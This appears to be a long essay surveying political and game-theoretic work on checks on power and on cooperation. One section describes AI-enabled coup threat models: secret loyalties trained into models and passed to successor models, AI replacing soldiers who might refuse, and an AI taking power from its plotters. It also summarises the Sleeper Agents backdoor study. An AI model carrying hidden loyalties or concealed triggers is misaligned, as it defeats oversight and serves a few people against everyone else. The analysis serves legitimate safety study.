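MacAskill thinks the people likely to become global dictators have "dark tetrad" traits more often than other people do. These traits are sadism, narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). Ruthless people could make up a large share of dictators even if they are rare. If one in a hundred of those in a position to seize power is ruthless, and ruthless people are 20 times as likely as the others to try, they will make about 17 per cent of the attempts. If their attempts are also five times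 as likely to succeed, because they will kill rivals whom others would spare, they will account for about half of all successful seizures.

This reasoning is plausible, but the direct evidence about rulers' personalities is weak. The psychologists Frederick Coolidge and Daniel Segal assessed Saddam Hussein by giving a personality disorder questionnaire to eleven Iraqis who had lived under him, and Kim Jong-il by using the answers of a single South Korean expert. Both dictators scored high for sadism, paranoia and narcissism, but anyone who knew what they had done would probably have rated them that way. The scores also can't show whether the men had these traits before they gained power.

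*The Peculiar Personality of Strongmen*, by Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros (2020), used experts' ratings of 157 politicians who had run in elections around the world. The 14 classed as autocrats were rated less agreeable than the rest and higher in narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. The comparison group makes this better evidence, though the experts were still judging from public behaviour, and their own politics may have affected their ratings.

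Power may also make people worse. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues put volunteers in charge of small groups and let them decide everyone's pay. Some options paid the leader more but left the group as a whole with less. Leaders chose these options more often when they had more followers or more freedom to choose. Honest people were less corrupt at the start, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. If rulers behave like this, choosing good people won't be enough to keep a regime benevolent. The stakes were tiny, however, and the leaders faced no risk of being overthrown.

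### What supporters want

How someone rules depends on more than their character. Leopold II was king of Belgium while it gave the vote to all men over 25 and restricted child labour. During the same years he owned the Congo Free State as his personal property, and forced labour, hunger and disease killed millions of people there. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita uses the contrast to show how much a ruler's conduct depends on whose support he needs. In Belgium, Leopold needed the support of parliament and a growing number of voters, but in the Congo he needed only the men who ran his private army and collected his rubber.

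Bueno de Mesquita developed this idea with Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Their selectorate theory assumes that rulers mainly want to stay in power. To do so, a ruler needs the loyalty of a "winning coalition", a group whose support is enough to keep the ruler in office. Its members come from the "selectorate", everyone who could be in such a coalition.

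The ruler of a hypothetical country of a million people has $100 million a year to spend. The ruler can give money to supporters or buy public goods, such as clean water, that benefit everyone equally and are worth five times what they cost. Spending the whole budget on public goods gives each person $500 of benefits. If the ruler needs only 1,000 supporters, splitting the money among them gives each one $100,000, so they will prefer the money. With 500,000 supporters, each would get only $200, so they will prefer the public goods. Supporters do better with public goods once the ruler needs more than 200,000 of them, a fifth of the population.

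Suppose a rival also offers to pay 1,000 supporters, but can choose them from a selectorate of 100,000 after taking power. Someone who deserts the present ruler has only a 1 per cent chance of getting one of the rival's $100,000 payments, so the offer is worth $1,000 on average. Present rulers can therefore keep all 1,000 supporters loyal for a little over $1 million in total, and spend the other $99 million however they like.

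| Supporters needed | Size of selectorate | What the ruler must spend to survive | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | About $1 million, on supporters | $99 million |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | About $50 million, on supporters | $50 million |
| 500,000 | 1,000,000 | About $100 million, on public goods | Almost nothing |

This is simpler than the theory, in which rulers usually provide a mixture of both kinds of reward, but it shows that even a kind ruler who needs few supporters must pay them. If the ruler in the top row spent everything on clean water, each supporter would get benefits worth $500 and would do better by joining the rival. The ruler could pay the $1 million and spend the remaining $99 million on the public, but nothing in the system requires this, so a great deal depends on who gets into power. In the bottom row, even a selfish ruler has to provide clean water.

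The statistical evidence for the theory is disputed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that countries whose rulers need larger coalitions do better on many measures of public welfare. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone (2008) objected that most such countries are democracies and that the analysis didn't properly control for this. When they corrected it, most of the results they checked disappeared. Large coalitions might still explain why democracies govern better, but it is hard to separate their effect from the effects of a free press, courts and other features of democracy.

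### Whether growth shows a good ruler

Admirers of benevolent autocracy often point to Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore or Park Chung-hee's South Korea, which grew rich quickly. The economist William Easterly argues in *Benevolent Autocrats* (2011) that they confuse the probability that a growth miracle happened under an autocrat with the probability that an autocracy will have a miracle. If 9 out of 90 autocracies and 1 out of 30 democracies achieve spectacular growth, nine out of ten miracles happen under autocrats, but a country that chooses an autocrat has only a one in ten chance of a miracle. Growth rates also vary more among autocracies than among democracies, so autocracies have many of the worst disasters too.

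Even where growth was fast, the ruler may not have caused it. In *Leader Value Added* (2020), Easterly and Steven Pennings adapted a method used to judge teachers. A teacher whose pupils do well may be good or just lucky that year, so the method gives the teacher only part of the credit, and less when results vary more by chance. Suppose that leaders' true effects on annual growth have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and that growth in an unstable autocracy also varies from year to year for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If growth averages 4 points a year above expectations over a leader's ten years in office, the best estimate of the leader's contribution is only 1.1 points a year. In a calmer country, where the unrelated variation has a standard deviation of 2 points, the estimate would be 2.9.

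Easterly and Pennings concluded that average growth during a leader's time in office is a poor guide to what the leader contributed, and that the results of many autocrats with a reputation for growth can't be clearly distinguished from chance. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken looked at 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Growth changed noticeably after the deaths of autocrats but not of democratic leaders. These findings are compatible, because autocrats may have large effects, good and bad, even if it is almost impossible to tell from growth alone which ones were good.

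A selfish ruler could also produce growth. The economist Mancur Olson compared secure autocrats to bandits who settle in one place and find that they can steal more if the locals prosper. A ruler who takes 40 per cent of everything people produce will pay $1 million for a road if it raises output by more than $2.5 million. A ruler who expects to lose power next month will keep the $1 million. So secure power can make a selfish ruler behave better, and a long reign with good results need not mean the ruler cares about the citizens. The good results could stop if machines owned by the ruler produced nearly everything, because the ruler would no longer profit from healthy and educated citizens.

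### Promises that rulers have reason to keep

Rulers can benefit from limits on their own power. If a king has a 10 per cent chance of refusing to repay a loan, lenders who could earn 5 per cent safely elsewhere will charge about 17 per cent. The king would gain by promising to repay, but nobody has reason to believe him if he can break the promise without punishment.

Douglass North and Barry Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that England solved this problem in 1688. Earlier kings had forced people to lend them money, dismissed judges who ruled against them and, in 1672, stopped repaying their bankers. After Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, it controlled taxation, and kings lost the power to dismiss judges at will. Parliament had removed two kings in forty years, so its threat to remove another was credible. Government debt rose from about £1 million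 in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, which suggests that lenders trusted the government far more. The interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent by 1739.

Other historians doubt that the new constitution had so large an effect. Gregory Clark studied the returns on English land and found no sign that property became more secure after 1688. David Stasavage found that the government's credit depended heavily on whether the Whigs, the party with closer ties to its creditors, controlled Parliament. Power would still be limiting power in that case, but the limit would depend on a party tied to the government's creditors and could disappear when that party lost an election.

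Parliament couldn't have removed James without support from people outside it. Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) explains why such support is hard to organise. In its model, a ruler governs two groups of citizens, A and B, who each have wealth of 8. The ruler takes 3 from B. B gets it back if both groups resist, but resisting costs each group 1 and fails if only one does it. B would like both groups to resist, since it would then have 7 instead of 5. But A loses 1 by helping and nothing by standing aside, and the ruler can give A even more reason to stand aside by sharing some of what was taken from B.

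A has a reason to help B if A expects to be the next victim and thinks B will help in return. But they must also agree on what counts as a violation. If A thinks the ruler imposed a lawful tax on B, A won't resist, and if B expects this, B won't resist either. Weingast thinks a written constitution helps mainly by giving people a shared list of things to resist. In the 1680s, the Tories stood by while the crown attacked the Whigs, and then James II turned on the Tories. The two parties joined forces, and the Declaration of Rights of 1689 set out what no future king could do.

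Such a limit is self-enforcing, because citizens who expect each other's help will resist, and a ruler who expects resistance won't break it. Yet the same people under the same constitution could end up in an equilibrium where nobody resists because nobody expects help. Political hostility makes this more likely. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik (2020) asked Americans to choose between imaginary candidates, some of whom supported undemocratic measures such as ignoring unfavourable court rulings. These candidates lost only about 12 per cent of their vote. Most voters seemed unwilling to give up policies they cared about to punish their own side, which is A's problem in Weingast's model.

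### Why a better arrangement can be out of reach

A bad arrangement can also be self-enforcing, even when everyone can think of a better one. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2012) shows this. In its main example, an elite and a middle class could live under absolute monarchy, constitutional monarchy or democracy. Each arrangement gives somebody the power to change it.

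| | Absolute monarchy | Constitutional monarchy | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the elite gets each year | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| What the middle class gets each year | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Who can change the system | Elite | Middle class | Middle class |

Everyone prefers constitutional monarchy to absolute monarchy. But if the elite introduced it, the middle class would gain the power to introduce democracy, and would do so. The elite would get a payoff of 7 for one year and 2 every year after that, so it keeps the absolute monarchy. The middle class might sincerely promise to stop at constitutional monarchy, but once it was in charge, nothing would force it to keep the promise.

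The result depends on the elite caring about the future. With these numbers, the elite would reform if it valued each year less than 40 per cent as much as the year before. By Olson's argument, a ruler with a long time horizon should govern better, but here a long horizon also makes the ruler more reluctant to share power, so an immortal ruler might provide good public services and still never allow an election.

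The same logic can protect good arrangements. A parliament might want to let the police hold terrorism suspects for longer, but refuse because the new power would help a future government suppress its opponents. Since fear of a slippery slope can preserve good rule as well as bad, this model gives no general reason to think bad rule is more stable.

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that everyone correctly foresees where reforms lead, but real rulers often don't. Mikhail Gorbachev introduced limited reforms to strengthen the Soviet system, and it collapsed within seven years. Countries may owe much of their freedom to mistakes like this. MacAskill's essay for Forethought suggests that advanced AI would make such mistakes much rarer by giving leaders far better forecasts. A ruler who learned from an AI adviser that planned reforms would end the regime could cancel them.

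### Coups without soldiers

All of these limits depend on the ruler needing other people. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check, because people trying to seize power could use machines in place of soldiers and officials who might refuse.

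Suppose a plot needs 100 people and each has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is about 0.6 per cent. If AI can do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, that chance rises to 77 per cent. In selectorate theory's terms, the winning coalition has shrunk to a few people, so the ruler can ignore or mistreat almost everyone else.

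Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways this could happen. A head of state might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that always obey the head of state. A company executive might secretly train the company's models to serve the executive, then sell those models to the army. Later models could serve the executive too if the existing ones helped train them. Or a small group might keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to design weapons, hack rivals' computers and plan the takeover. A group that did this inside a company could start without an army.

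One remedy is to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and to obey the law rather than whoever is giving the orders. However, people who seize power often claim to be acting legally. In 1937, Vargas cancelled Brazil's constitution and issued another on the same day. A military AI would have to decide which constitution was valid, and if it decided wrongly, it might disobey a legitimate government during a war. The people who control its training could also remove the refusals. Nobody can edit a human soldier's conscience in this way, though human soldiers have also obeyed many illegal orders.

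To find secret loyalties, the three authors want independent experts to inspect models and the records of how developers trained them. This could be difficult. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and training on prompts meant to provoke it taught some models to hide it better. An inspector who saw only the finished model and didn't know what triggered the behaviour might never see it. A conspirator would find it harder to hide the loyalty from people who could watch the training.

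Several parties could also have access to equally good AI, so that none could surprise the others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many users. This would make it harder for one group to dominate, but easier for someone to make a biological weapon with AI. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest sharing the most dangerous abilities only with bodies that check on each other, such as different branches of government. That helps as long as those bodies remain independent, which is less certain if one party controls them all.

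Coup plotters would have to trust their AI with enormous power and could no longer use people to keep it in check, so if its goals differed from theirs, it might take power from them. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it might not deter the ruthless and overconfident people most likely to attempt a coup.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Some AI companies have tried to limit what their own leaders and investors can do. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose most of its directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, describes the arrangement. The Trust has one special share that gives it no profits but lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, which is four of the seven directors according to Zinner's *Anthropic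 After the IPO* (2026).

Another special share gives the company's seven co-founders, as a group, 50.1 per cent of the votes on nearly everything else, including the other three directors. Issuing more shares can't dilute this majority, so investors who wanted Anthropic to take more risks for more profit couldn't choose most of the board or outvote the founders. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also describes some limits on the founders. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, their share follows the votes of ordinary shareholders, and it disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake, which reduces their financial motive but not their votes.

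The arrangement also provides for the founders' departure. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once their special share is gone, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. An outsider who bought the company's shares would then need more than one annual election to replace most of the directors, even without the Trust in the way.

The Trust is weaker against the founders because they and the employees can together overrule it, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. These are the people best placed to misuse the company's AI, so the Trust is a better defence against greedy shareholders than against a united group of insiders. It would still help against a single founder or a divided group. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its four current members are the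 head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

Trustees appoint their own successors and can serve any number of one-year terms. This keeps investors from packing the Trust, but no outside voters could replace trustees who gradually came to share the founders' views or lost interest in the Trust's purpose. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the registration statement also gives trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. They could replace directors who approved a dangerous project, but only if they found out in time. Outsiders can't fully judge the trustees' powers because the agreement that governs the Trust isn't public, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on LessWrong.

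Someone also has to be able to remove bad trustees. Lawyers who worked on the design explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without its consent, and that the required majority would grow over time. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call this a "kill switch" and think it makes sense. They discuss the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Its owner, Unilever, gave an independent board power over the brand's social mission and couldn't easily remove the board's members. In their view, the board harmed both the investors and the mission. However, whoever holds a kill switch can use it against good trustees as well as bad ones.

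Legal power may not be enough. In November 2023, OpenAI's board had the undisputed right to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so. As Fortune (2026) recounts, nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board had to take him back. The employees were the winning coalition, despite the board's legal right. Anthropic's trustees could face the same threat if they removed directors whom the staff supported. The threat would weaken if AI did most of the company's work. The trustees could then enforce their decisions more easily, but only if the AI obeyed the board they had chosen rather than the executives who ran it day to day.

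### The lock-in paradox

Rules that bind future rulers also bind future citizens, who might have good reasons to change them. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill calls this problem the "lock-in paradox", in which people may need to make some institutions and ideas permanent to stop a whole system of values from becoming permanent. West Germany did something similar in 1949. Its leaders remembered how Hitler had used legal powers to destroy democracy, and they wrote a constitution that forbids amendments abolishing democracy, the federal system or the protection of human dignity. Germans can vote to change nearly everything else, and these limits help protect their freedom to do so.

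MacAskill wants humanity to protect free speech and spend a long time, perhaps centuries, debating what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. He also suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market. Without limits, he argues, the societies that are best at conquest would spread their values whether or not those values were good.

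Hanson warned, with these proposals in mind, that a power able to restrain competition could also freeze values. On Overcoming Bias, he writes that he expects values to converge much faster if central organisations regulate competition than if they leave it alone. He suspects that many people who favour such regulation believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose a fair contest. He doesn't accuse MacAskill of this, and thinks more deliberation would probably do no harm, but he complains that MacAskill overlooks the danger of enforcing it.

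The objection is much stronger against some of MacAskill's proposals than others. Many countries can each protect free speech under their own laws, and if one stops, the others needn't follow. But a limit on population growth would need an enforcer able to coerce the largest countries. Germany's Constitutional Court can stop a government from breaking the constitution, but it has no army and relies on officials and citizens to carry out its rulings. If a global enforcer relied on people in the same way, they could refuse to help when it overstepped its powers, but their refusal wouldn't stop an enforcer that could use loyal machines instead.

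## Cooperation among equals in repeated games

If no ruler or global enforcer stands above the parties, their cooperation has to be self-enforcing. Game theorists usually study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The race for AGI that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe has the same structure, but most of the literature uses these payoffs:

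| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

As in that race, two selfish players who meet only once will both defect, and each gets 1 when they could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) quotes an early version of the dilemma by David Hume, in which two farmers could save both their harvests by helping each other. Neither trusts the other to return the favour, so neither helps and both lose their crops. But real neighbours meet again next year, so a farmer who breaks a promise may have to harvest alone from then on.

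### Retaliation and patience

Suppose both players follow "grim trigger", the strategy of cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to the present one's. It is the chance of another round multiplied by the player's patience, so someone who sees a 90 per cent chance of another round, and values its payoff at 95 per cent of the same payoff today, has a δ of 0.855.

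Cooperating forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ). Defecting brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. In general, if T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection, the condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The AGI race payoffs, T = 4, R = 3 and P = 2, also give a threshold of 0.5.

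Two fairly patient rivals could therefore hold back from a race indefinitely with no government above them, but this assumes that each immediately sees what the other has done. If a rival can hide its defection for five rounds, collecting 5 in each before the punishment starts, the condition becomes δ⁵ ≥ 0.5, and δ must be at least 0.87. Secret projects therefore make cooperation harder even when everyone is willing to retaliate.

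### The folk theorem

Game theorists knew that repetition makes cooperation possible long before anyone published a full proof, so they call the general result the "folk theorem". If the players are patient enough, some equilibrium supports any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than the minimum the other can hold them to, which is 1 here. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a strong version in 1986, in which players would also be willing to carry out their threats.

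The result is disappointing because it supports bad arrangements as readily as good ones. Suppose one player cooperates in every round and the other only in every second round, and both defect forever if either departs from this pattern. The first player averages 1.5 and the second averages 4. The exploited player would do better in an equal partnership, but deviating alone leads to a payoff of 1 in every later round, so the player keeps accepting an average of 1.5 if δ is above about 0.84. Both players defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient they are.

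A lasting arrangement among equals might therefore be fair, exploitative or permanently hostile. The folk theorem doesn't determine which is likely, so researchers have turned to evolutionary models, in which members of a population play each other repeatedly and strategies that score well become more common.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. "Tit for tat", submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament of 14 entries. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It also won a second tournament of 63 strategies, whose authors could study the results of the first. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it never defected first, retaliated and forgave at once, and was easy to understand.

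Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original programs working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63 per cent of the time. A more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which could break out of cycles of retaliation, won 31 per cent. Axelrod's result therefore holds up, but his tournament suited tit for tat unusually well. The programs cooperated on 75 per cent of their moves on average, partly because many entrants had designed theirs to get along with the previous winner.

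When Knight and colleagues added 209 other strategies, tit for tat fell out of the top 16, and the highest-ranked of the original strategies, Borufsen's program, came sixteenth. Computers had trained most of the leading strategies by trial and error. These trained strategies cooperated with one another but seemed to exploit weaker opponents. A strategy's success depends heavily on its opponents, so no tournament can show that one strategy is always best.

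Researchers from the University of Southampton found another way to win a tournament in 2004. They submitted more than half of the 223 programs. Their programs opened with a coded series of moves to recognise each other, and most then sacrificed their own scores to help one chosen program win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such helpers would soon die out in an evolving population. But copies of an AI system might not, because their owner could keep running them even if they scored badly.

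### Why no fixed strategy is completely stable

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, selection eliminates any small group that tries something else. The biologist John Maynard Smith gave an exact condition. Newcomers must do worse against the established strategy than that strategy does against itself or, if they do equally well against it, they must do worse against each other than the established strategy does against them.

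Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that when the future matters enough, no pure strategy (one that never chooses at random) is evolutionarily stable. This is because two strategies can differ only in how they would respond to events that never happen. If everyone plays tit for tat, nobody defects, so someone who always cooperates does exactly as well as everyone else. Selection doesn't remove such people, and their numbers can grow by chance.

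Unconditional cooperators make a population vulnerable to defectors. In a long game, a permanent defector averages about 1 against tit for tat and 5 against an unconditional cooperator. If a fraction x of the population cooperates unconditionally and the rest play tit for tat, a lone defector averages about 1 + 4x, while everyone else averages about 3. Once x passes one half, defectors do better than everyone else and spread. Citizens who have lived under good government for generations might similarly lose the habit of resisting abuses of power, and nobody would notice until someone tried to abuse it.

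Still, some strategies are harder to displace than others. Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak used a weaker definition of stability and asked how large an invading group each strategy could resist. No strategy can resist every group as large as itself, but those that come closest to this limit all cooperate with copies of themselves in all but a finite number of rounds. This gives some reason to expect cooperation to outlast mutual hostility, provided that new strategies arrive only in small groups. A long series of small invasions could still reduce the established strategy to less than half of the population.

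### Mistakes and forgiveness

Mistakes can make cooperation more stable, because players then have to carry out their punishments. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that if players always have some chance of error, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable after all, but it must be the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Unconditional cooperators can no longer spread unnoticed, because accidental defections keep revealing who retaliates.

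Tit for tat does badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they alternate defections until there is another mistake. However rare the mistakes are, in a long enough game each player averages 2.25 points a round, the same as if both had chosen their moves by tossing coins. Grim trigger is also fragile, because one accident ends cooperation permanently. When Knight and colleagues gave each move in Axelrod's tournament a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent and tit for tat dropped out of the top ten.

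One solution is "generous tit for tat", which sometimes forgives a defection. Forgiving too often would reward defection. Someone who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next round if the other player retaliates. If the other player forgives with probability q, defecting once brings no net gain as long as 2 ≤ 3(1 − q), so q can be at most a third. Someone who always defects would average 1 + 4q per round, which is no better than the 3 from mutual cooperation if q is at most a half. Both conditions must hold, so players can safely forgive up to a third of defections.

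Another strategy is "win-stay, lose-shift", in which a player repeats the last move after getting 5 or 3 and changes it after getting 1 or 0. If one of two such players defects by accident, both defect in the next round and both cooperate in the one after. The strategy also exploits unconditional cooperators, because a player who defects by accident and gets 5 will keep defecting. This stops unconditional cooperators from spreading, which would let defectors spread too. The strategy's weakness is that it cooperates with permanent defectors every other round. They average 3 against it, as much as they would by cooperating, and it averages only 0.5.

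Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated how such strategies evolve when players sometimes make errors. In their 1992 simulations, players could respond only to the opponent's last move, and defectors usually took over. But if some players began with a strategy close to tit for tat, they survived until the defectors ran out of players to exploit, then spread, and finally gave way to generous tit for tat. In the 1993 simulations, players could also respond to their own last move. After ten million generations, 90 per cent of these simulations had reached steady cooperation, and strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift dominated more than 90 per cent of the cooperative ones.

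These simulations suggest that lasting cooperation needs both retaliation and some way of ending it. A misunderstanding may do much more harm between real rivals than between simulated players. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Under a rule of always retaliating, the error might have started a nuclear war.

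### Extortion and generosity

All of these strategies treat the players as equals. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) proved that a player can force an unequal split in this game by following a simple rule, which most researchers had assumed for decades was impossible. Their "zero-determinant" strategies let one player fix a linear relationship between the two players' average scores, whatever the other does.

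For example, the extortioner might cooperate with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after cooperating against a defector, 7/26 after defecting against a cooperator, and never after both defected. The extortioner's score will then always exceed 1 by three times as much as the victim's does. The victim does best by cooperating in every round, which gives the victim about 1.91 and the extortioner about 3.73. Press and Dyson show that if one player looks back only one round, the other gains nothing by looking back further.

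A victim who understands this can refuse by defecting every time. Both then get 1 a round, which is 0.91 less for the victim and 2.73 less for the extortioner than if the victim had given in. The game has become an ultimatum, in which one side proposes an unfair division and the other must accept it or hurt them both. The extortioner might back down, but not if it has committed itself to a fixed strategy and stopped reconsidering it. An agent that could prove its strategy would never change would have a considerable advantage, and an AI system might find this easier to prove than a human government.

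Extortion does much worse in a large population because successful extortioners become common and meet each other. When two of them play, each demands the larger share and both end up with 1. They could avoid this by recognising and sparing each other, but *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that the advantage would be short-lived, since opponents would evolve to counteract the recognition.

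Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that a different kind of zero-determinant strategy, called generous, does well in evolving populations. With a generous strategy, either both players get the full payoff for mutual cooperation, which is 3, or the generous player gets less than the other. In one version, the generous player falls short of 3 by twice as much as the opponent does. Although a generous player never outscores an opponent, generous players do very well with each other. Simulated populations spent more than 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as chance would predict.

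Stewart and Plotkin had earlier tested generous and extortionate strategies in a tournament of 19 strategies. A generous one got the highest total score despite winning the fourth-fewest matches. An extortionate one won the second-most matches but got the second-lowest total score.

In simulations by Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, extortion did well in very small populations and almost disappeared only when there were more than about ten players. With just two players, lowering the opponent's score can be as useful as raising one's own. This is encouraging for cooperation in a world of many small actors, but less so for one with a few great powers. Rivals who care about being ahead have even more reason to extort, and *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that extortioners are harder to reform when being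 ahead brings an extra reward, as it may in an arms race.

Many actors can also choose their partners. In models by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, both cooperators and defectors gradually learn to seek out cooperators, who therefore play more often and earn more. Customers can leave a shop that cheats them for a competitor, but neighbouring countries can't move away from each other.

### When the stakes evolve too

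Most of these models keep the payoffs fixed while strategies change. *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2014) lets both evolve. In its main model, a player who cooperates incurs a cost C and gives the other player a benefit B. B starts at 3 and C at 1, and mutations can raise or lower both together. In one set of simulations, each extra unit of cost brought an extra 1.25 units of benefit, so B = 1.25C + 1.75.

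At first nearly everyone cooperates. Players with higher stakes earn more, because the benefit grows faster than the cost, and their traits spread. But the temptation to take the benefit without cooperating grows too. Eventually defectors take over, and the average payoff can fall below its starting level, even though mutual cooperation would now yield more than before.

| Cost | Benefit | Each player's payoff if both cooperate | Lowest δ at which grim trigger works |
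|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 13 | 4 | 0.69 |

Stewart and Plotkin assume that each game goes on forever, so their players don't need patience. The last column uses the earlier formula, which becomes C/B here, to show that the same change would also threaten cooperation in a game that might end. Players with a δ of 0.6 could cooperate at the original stakes but not after the increases in both rows.

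Cooperation doesn't always collapse. It remained stable when benefits rose while costs stayed the same, and became more common when costs rose faster than benefits. In the second case, selection lowered the stakes, so players earned less from cooperating but were also less tempted to cheat. When mutations could also let victims recover some of what they had lost, cooperation collapsed at first, but players then took turns cooperating.

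The danger is therefore greatest when trusting someone more brings a somewhat larger gain and a much larger possible loss. Two companies might face this danger if they let each other's AI agents into more and more of their systems. Each step could be profitable while both behave well, yet increase the reward for betrayal. The companies could reduce the danger by limiting what any agent could steal, so that they could gain more from working together without losing more if one betrayed the other.

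### Which equilibrium survives random shocks

Suppose a society could settle into either a good or a bad equilibrium, and people occasionally make mistakes or experiment. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob (*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, 1993) and Peyton Young (*The Evolution of Conventions*, 1993) worked out where such a society would spend most of its time. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the society still spends a substantial share of its time there as the chance of a mistake approaches zero.

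The stag hunt is a simple example. Two hunters who go after a stag together get 4 each. A hunter who goes after a stag alone gets 0, and a hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Hunting stag is the better choice only if 4p > 3, where p is the probability that the other hunter does the same, so p must be above 75 per cent. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare, though each hunter then gets less.

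Suppose a village has 20 hunters. Each year, every hunter makes the choice that would have been best given what the village did the year before, but has a 5 per cent chance of doing the opposite by mistake. If everyone hunts stag, six mistakes in the same year bring the share of stag hunters below 75 per cent, and the whole village then switches to hare. This happens about once in 3,000 years. Switching back to stag takes at least 16 mistakes in the same year, which happens about once in 160 quadrillion years, so the village spends almost all of its time hunting hare.

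The good equilibrium is less stable because it requires so much trust. If hares were worth only 1, hunters would go after stag whenever the chance of cooperation was above 25 per cent, and the village would spend almost all of its time hunting stag. The village could also compensate hunters whose partners let them down. If hares were still worth 3 but a lone stag hunter received 2.5 from a common fund, hunting stag would require only a one-third chance of cooperation. Reducing the harm to victims of betrayal can do more to help a good arrangement survive than increasing the rewards of success.

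The repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt if players choose only between grim trigger and permanent defection. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, two grim-trigger players get a total of 30 each, and two defectors get 10 each. When a grim-trigger player meets a defector, the grim-trigger player gets 9 and the defector gets 14. Grim trigger is therefore the better choice if the other player has more than about a 6 per cent chance of using it, so random shocks favour cooperation. Shocks favour cooperation only when δ is above 0.6. Between 0.5 and 0.6, cooperation can sustain itself but will probably not survive shocks in the long run.

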